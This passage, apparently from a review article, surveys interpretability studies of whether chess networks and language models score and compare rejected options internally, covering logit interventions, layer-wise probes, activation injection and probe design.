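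The paper gives raw logits for one intervention. In the position with the mate on h7, the researchers removed an early feature that detects White's pawn on g2, in front of the king.

| Move | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 | 3.53 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 26.1% | 0.3% |

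One move's logit rose and the logits of two others fell. The log-odds between those two also changed, from 0.31 to 1.45. The feature represents only a pawn. If it represented a move's score, these changes would be good evidence of competition between the moves. But several moves can depend on the same pawn without depending on each other, just as a headwind can make flying on worse for the drone and recharging better.

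A feature in the last layer is more suggestive of comparison. In a sample of its activations, 99.2% were on the target square of the network's top move, and it was active on 78.7% of such squares. The network may therefore pick out its top move before the policy head runs. But a feature that only rose with each move's own score could produce similar figures, because Lin and colleagues counted it as active only above a tenth of its maximum. Researchers could test for comparison by directly raising another move's score and seeing whether the feature disappears from the original top move's target square.

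### Winning moves that the network drops

Some moves rank first at a middle layer of the network but not in its final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* measures which moves another 15-layer Leela transformer favors at each layer by setting the outputs of all later layers to zero and passing the remaining activations through the policy head. In puzzles with one clearly winning move, an intermediate layer often ranks that move first, but the complete network plays a different one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

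The same network has a value head. The researchers played both moves on the board, the correct one and the one the policy preferred, and ran the network on the two resulting positions. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher. (The puzzles are a selection of the policy's failures, so this is not how often the two heads disagree in ordinary games.)

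A policy head can thus choose against the estimates of a value head that shares its trunk. In the forward pass that chose the move, the value head produced one number, for the position on the board, so the two values did not yet exist. The researchers' code generated the two alternatives and compared them, as the program does in value-only chess. In nearly all of these positions, the network did not pick the move with the best value, though someone who had seen only the accurate value head might have concluded that it would.

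The training objective does not explain the failures. The search that produces Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move when the researchers ran it on these puzzles, so training on them would have pushed the policy toward the solution. The researchers suspect that the policy learned a general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in positions that require a sacrifice.

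To test this, they used hand-written measures from an older version of Stockfish, such as how strongly the opponent threatens the player's pieces. They calculated which direction in the activations makes the policy give more weight to reducing such threats, then pushed the second-to-last layer's activations in the opposite direction. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Pushing in random directions worked much less well.

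A preference for safety clearly contributes to the final choice. But with the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the push does more than restore moves the network had already found. It seems to make the policy generally more aggressive, which usually helps in puzzles.

A network's leading move can change between layers without any comparison, so a forgotten puzzle does not by itself show that the network weighed a sacrifice against a safer move and rejected it. Suppose a sacrifice has a logit of 3 after an intermediate layer and a quiet move has 2.5. If a later layer subtracts 1 from the logits of risky moves and adds 0.5 to those of safe ones, the sacrifice falls to 2 and the quiet move rises to 3. The quiet move now leads, although neither logit depended on the other.

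The location of the change fits this simple account. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the last attention part, so the final feed-forward part must overturn it. That part processes each square separately, so it cannot combine information from two squares. It might still use the result of an earlier comparison if attention had already moved that result to the relevant square. Researchers could test this by changing the quiet move's internal score and checking whether the sacrifice's raw logit changes.

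### Looking ahead along two lines

Leela's networks also represent moves that come later in a line of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats an analysis by Jenner and colleagues, who found an attention head that carries information from the target square of the third move (the player's second) back to the target square of the first. This mechanism still works in forgotten puzzles. In one mate in two, deleting a single number in that head's attention pattern cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the network had information about the follow-up to a move it did not play.

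Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles to look for signs that the network follows two lines at once. In each puzzle, two first moves were about equally good and the network gave each a probability of around one half. Cruz copied activations from slightly altered boards onto the squares of one line and measured the effect on the other. Disturbing the first-move square of one line consistently raised the odds of the other line's first move. Disturbing its third-move square often did too, which suggests that the continuation of each line matters for the choice between them.

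This is good evidence that the network represents more than one line, but weaker evidence that the lines compete. Cruz calculated log-odds from the softmax's output, and the softmax would produce the same effect even if the network scored each move separately. Only the raw logits, or the odds of the first move against some third move, could show an interaction before the softmax.

The attention head's behavior suggests that the network processes the lines separately. When both lines had the pattern to which the head responds, it carried information backward along each line independently. This separation was less clear in positions with several possible checkmates, where attention sometimes spanned different lines. Cruz does not claim to have settled whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

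Together, the chess results partly satisfy the first of the six tests, because the networks carry information about moves they reject, and intervening on that information changes the output. However, the researchers did not check this information against the true value of each move, and they found nothing like the direct suppression between routes that occurs in the Sokoban network.

### Value signals in a model without a value head

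A language model normally acts without a value head, so anything resembling the value of an option has to be somewhere in the trunk.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for signals of temporal difference learning in Llama 3 70B while it learned small tasks from the history in its prompt. In one task, the model chose left or right twice per round, and only the second choice earned a reward. Over 30 rounds it often found the best route, although its weights never changed. A Q-learning model that took future rewards into account predicted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards.

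The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features in Llama that correlated with the Q-learning model's action values and temporal-difference errors. A temporal-difference error is the gap between the target in a Q-learning update and the current estimate. One feature in block 34 of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. Setting the feature to zero made Llama earn less and behave less like a Q-learner. Forcing it to a strongly negative value also weakened the signals for action values in later blocks.

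Similar features appeared when Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid. Removing four of them, each with a correlation of at least 0.75, made the predictions significantly worse, while removing unrelated features from the same blocks had little effect.

These experiments show that a model can form value-like signals in its trunk and use them. They only partly meet the first test, which requires separate scores for the options in one state, including the rejected one, because a signal for how good the state is would also correlate with the values of both actions there. The temporal-difference error involves a maximum over the next actions, but, as with V*, this does not show that Llama computes that maximum. Demircan and colleagues say that the circuits behind these signals remain unclear. Their interventions changed an error signal rather than the score of one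 action, so they don't show whether raising one action's value affects the signal for another.

### Utilities of single outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences among 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer. They varied the order and fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to each outcome, so that

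P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should prefer the first 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this formula better, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these utilities from a model's hidden states for a single outcome. The probes' accuracy also improved with model size and approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

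This is a partial result on the first of the six tests. The probes recover a score for each outcome, whether or not it wins a given pairing, and the same scale works for outcomes of very different kinds. But the probes might calculate the utilities rather than read them from the model, and showing that the model's choices depend on the utilities would require a swap, as in the second test.

A model can answer "A" or "B" consistently without comparing the two outcomes internally. The logit for "A" could be the utility of whatever outcome has that label, and likewise for "B". With utilities of 1 and 0, the softmax would give A a probability of 73%. The preferences would be free of cycles even if no part of the trunk related the two outcomes, so the comparison would again be imposed rather than learned. The formula used by Mazeika and colleagues subtracts one utility from the other, but that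 subtraction is part of the researchers' analysis.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) links hidden signals to choice more directly. Valence here means how good or bad a state is. Seven open-weight models wrote about different "zones" and later chose between them. In the most controlled version, the models wrote all the text without interference, and the researchers injected a pattern for good or bad only while building the cache, which stores activations from earlier text for later use. The visible words were the same in every condition, but the models' choices shifted in proportion to the injection's strength.

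The effect was nearly absent in a base model and emerged during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is relevant to the sixth test because it suggests that training created the link between valence and choice. But a base model has already been trained extensively, so it cannot replace the untrained network that the test requires. One would also expect the shift if each zone had a separate score and the output softmax simply turned those scores into choice probabilities. Berg and Kaiser thus provide evidence that later choices use a hidden evaluation, which a probe alone cannot show, but they do not settle whether the evaluations interact.

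### Amplifying the answer a model rejects

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) directly edited the signal for a rejected option. They studied Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B on two tasks. In one, the prompt might assert that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. In the other, the model must say which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

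To measure how strongly an answer was present, the researchers copied a hidden state into a separate run where the model had to describe something, and checked whether the description mentioned the answer. An answer's "dominance" is the share of layers and positions where it was mentioned. Rejected answers could have high dominance for a while. In 64% of cases where a model resisted a false claim and gave the true answer, the false answer was still strongly present during the reasoning but left no trace in the final logits.

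The intervention added a hidden state to the model's activations at every tenth token of the reasoning. This hidden state encoded the rejected answer but not the selected one. For Llama and Gemma, the gap between the two answers' logits moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer was amplified. For Llama on the factual task, the rate was 79% overall, compared with 53% for a random noise control and 42% for a control that used an unrelated hidden state.

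Changing the answer was harder, and a slightly stronger edit did so in 28% of cases. The answer still changed in 19% of cases when the model had to repeat its original reasoning word for word, so that only the hidden states differed. The signal can therefore affect the choice without passing through the written text.

This study comes closer to the first test than the others, because it finds rejected answers in the activations and shows that they matter. But dominance measures how strongly the model represents an answer, which may not reflect how good the answer is. A model could represent New York strongly because the prompt mentions it. The same doubt applies to the path channels in the Sokoban network.

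Some of the results also resemble competition. Claims in favour of the false answer raised its dominance and lowered the true answer's. But adding these claims changed the prompt, so each signal might have responded to the new text separately. The shift in the gap between the logits is similarly ambiguous, because amplifying New York could raise its logit, lower Paris's, or both.

Another experiment held the prompt fixed. The researchers gave a model 30 questions labeled with how dominant an answer had been in its own activations, and had it predict the label for new questions. When they then injected a state encoding the false answer, the share of Llama's predictions that the *true* answer had low dominance rose from 23% to 73%. This comes closest in these studies to the third test, in which researchers raise one option's signal and measure another's. However, they measured the model's prediction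 about the other signal rather than the signal itself.

The edit itself could also weaken the old answer. After adding the new state, the researchers rescaled the activations to their original length. If the old and new states are perpendicular and equally long, adding twice the new one and rescaling shrinks the old one to 45% of its size, whatever the model has learned. Adding an unrelated state should cause about the same shrinkage, but it moved the predicted labels by only 0.09 on average, compared with 0.52 for the rival answer's state. So shrinkage probably explains little of the effect. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary processing of the injected content could still explain it, and they leave open which components lead a model to settle on one answer. The fourth test would be to delete those components and check whether both answers then stay active.

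### Looking for paths that a model does not choose

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), the newest of these studies, shows how easily a probe can seem to find a rejected option. It tested whether a language model's hidden states contain the path the model will not take in small text-based worlds. A probe identified the unchosen paths correctly in only 2.0% of 293 matched pairs of worlds, while a baseline that received only the text and the model's choice did so in 19.5%.

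In a follow-up, Sion noticed that a probe can identify an unchosen path by elimination. If there are only two candidates, detecting the chosen one is enough to infer the other, even if the model never represented it as an alternative. A better design uses three options and pairs of worlds. In both worlds of a pair, the model chooses A, and the internal representations that the probe uses to identify B and C are identical. Only the rules differ, so that B continues to a further step in one world and C does in the other. A probe that relied only on the choice and these representations would give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be right at most half the time.

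The probe in the new design scored 52.1%, not significantly different from chance. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked a representation of the unchosen path, because a different probe or a different point in the network might reveal one. Sion also cites Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found information about correct but unused continuations in several tasks. Even a successful probe would have met only part of the first test, because it would show that the model represents where a rejected path leads, not that it assigns the path a score.
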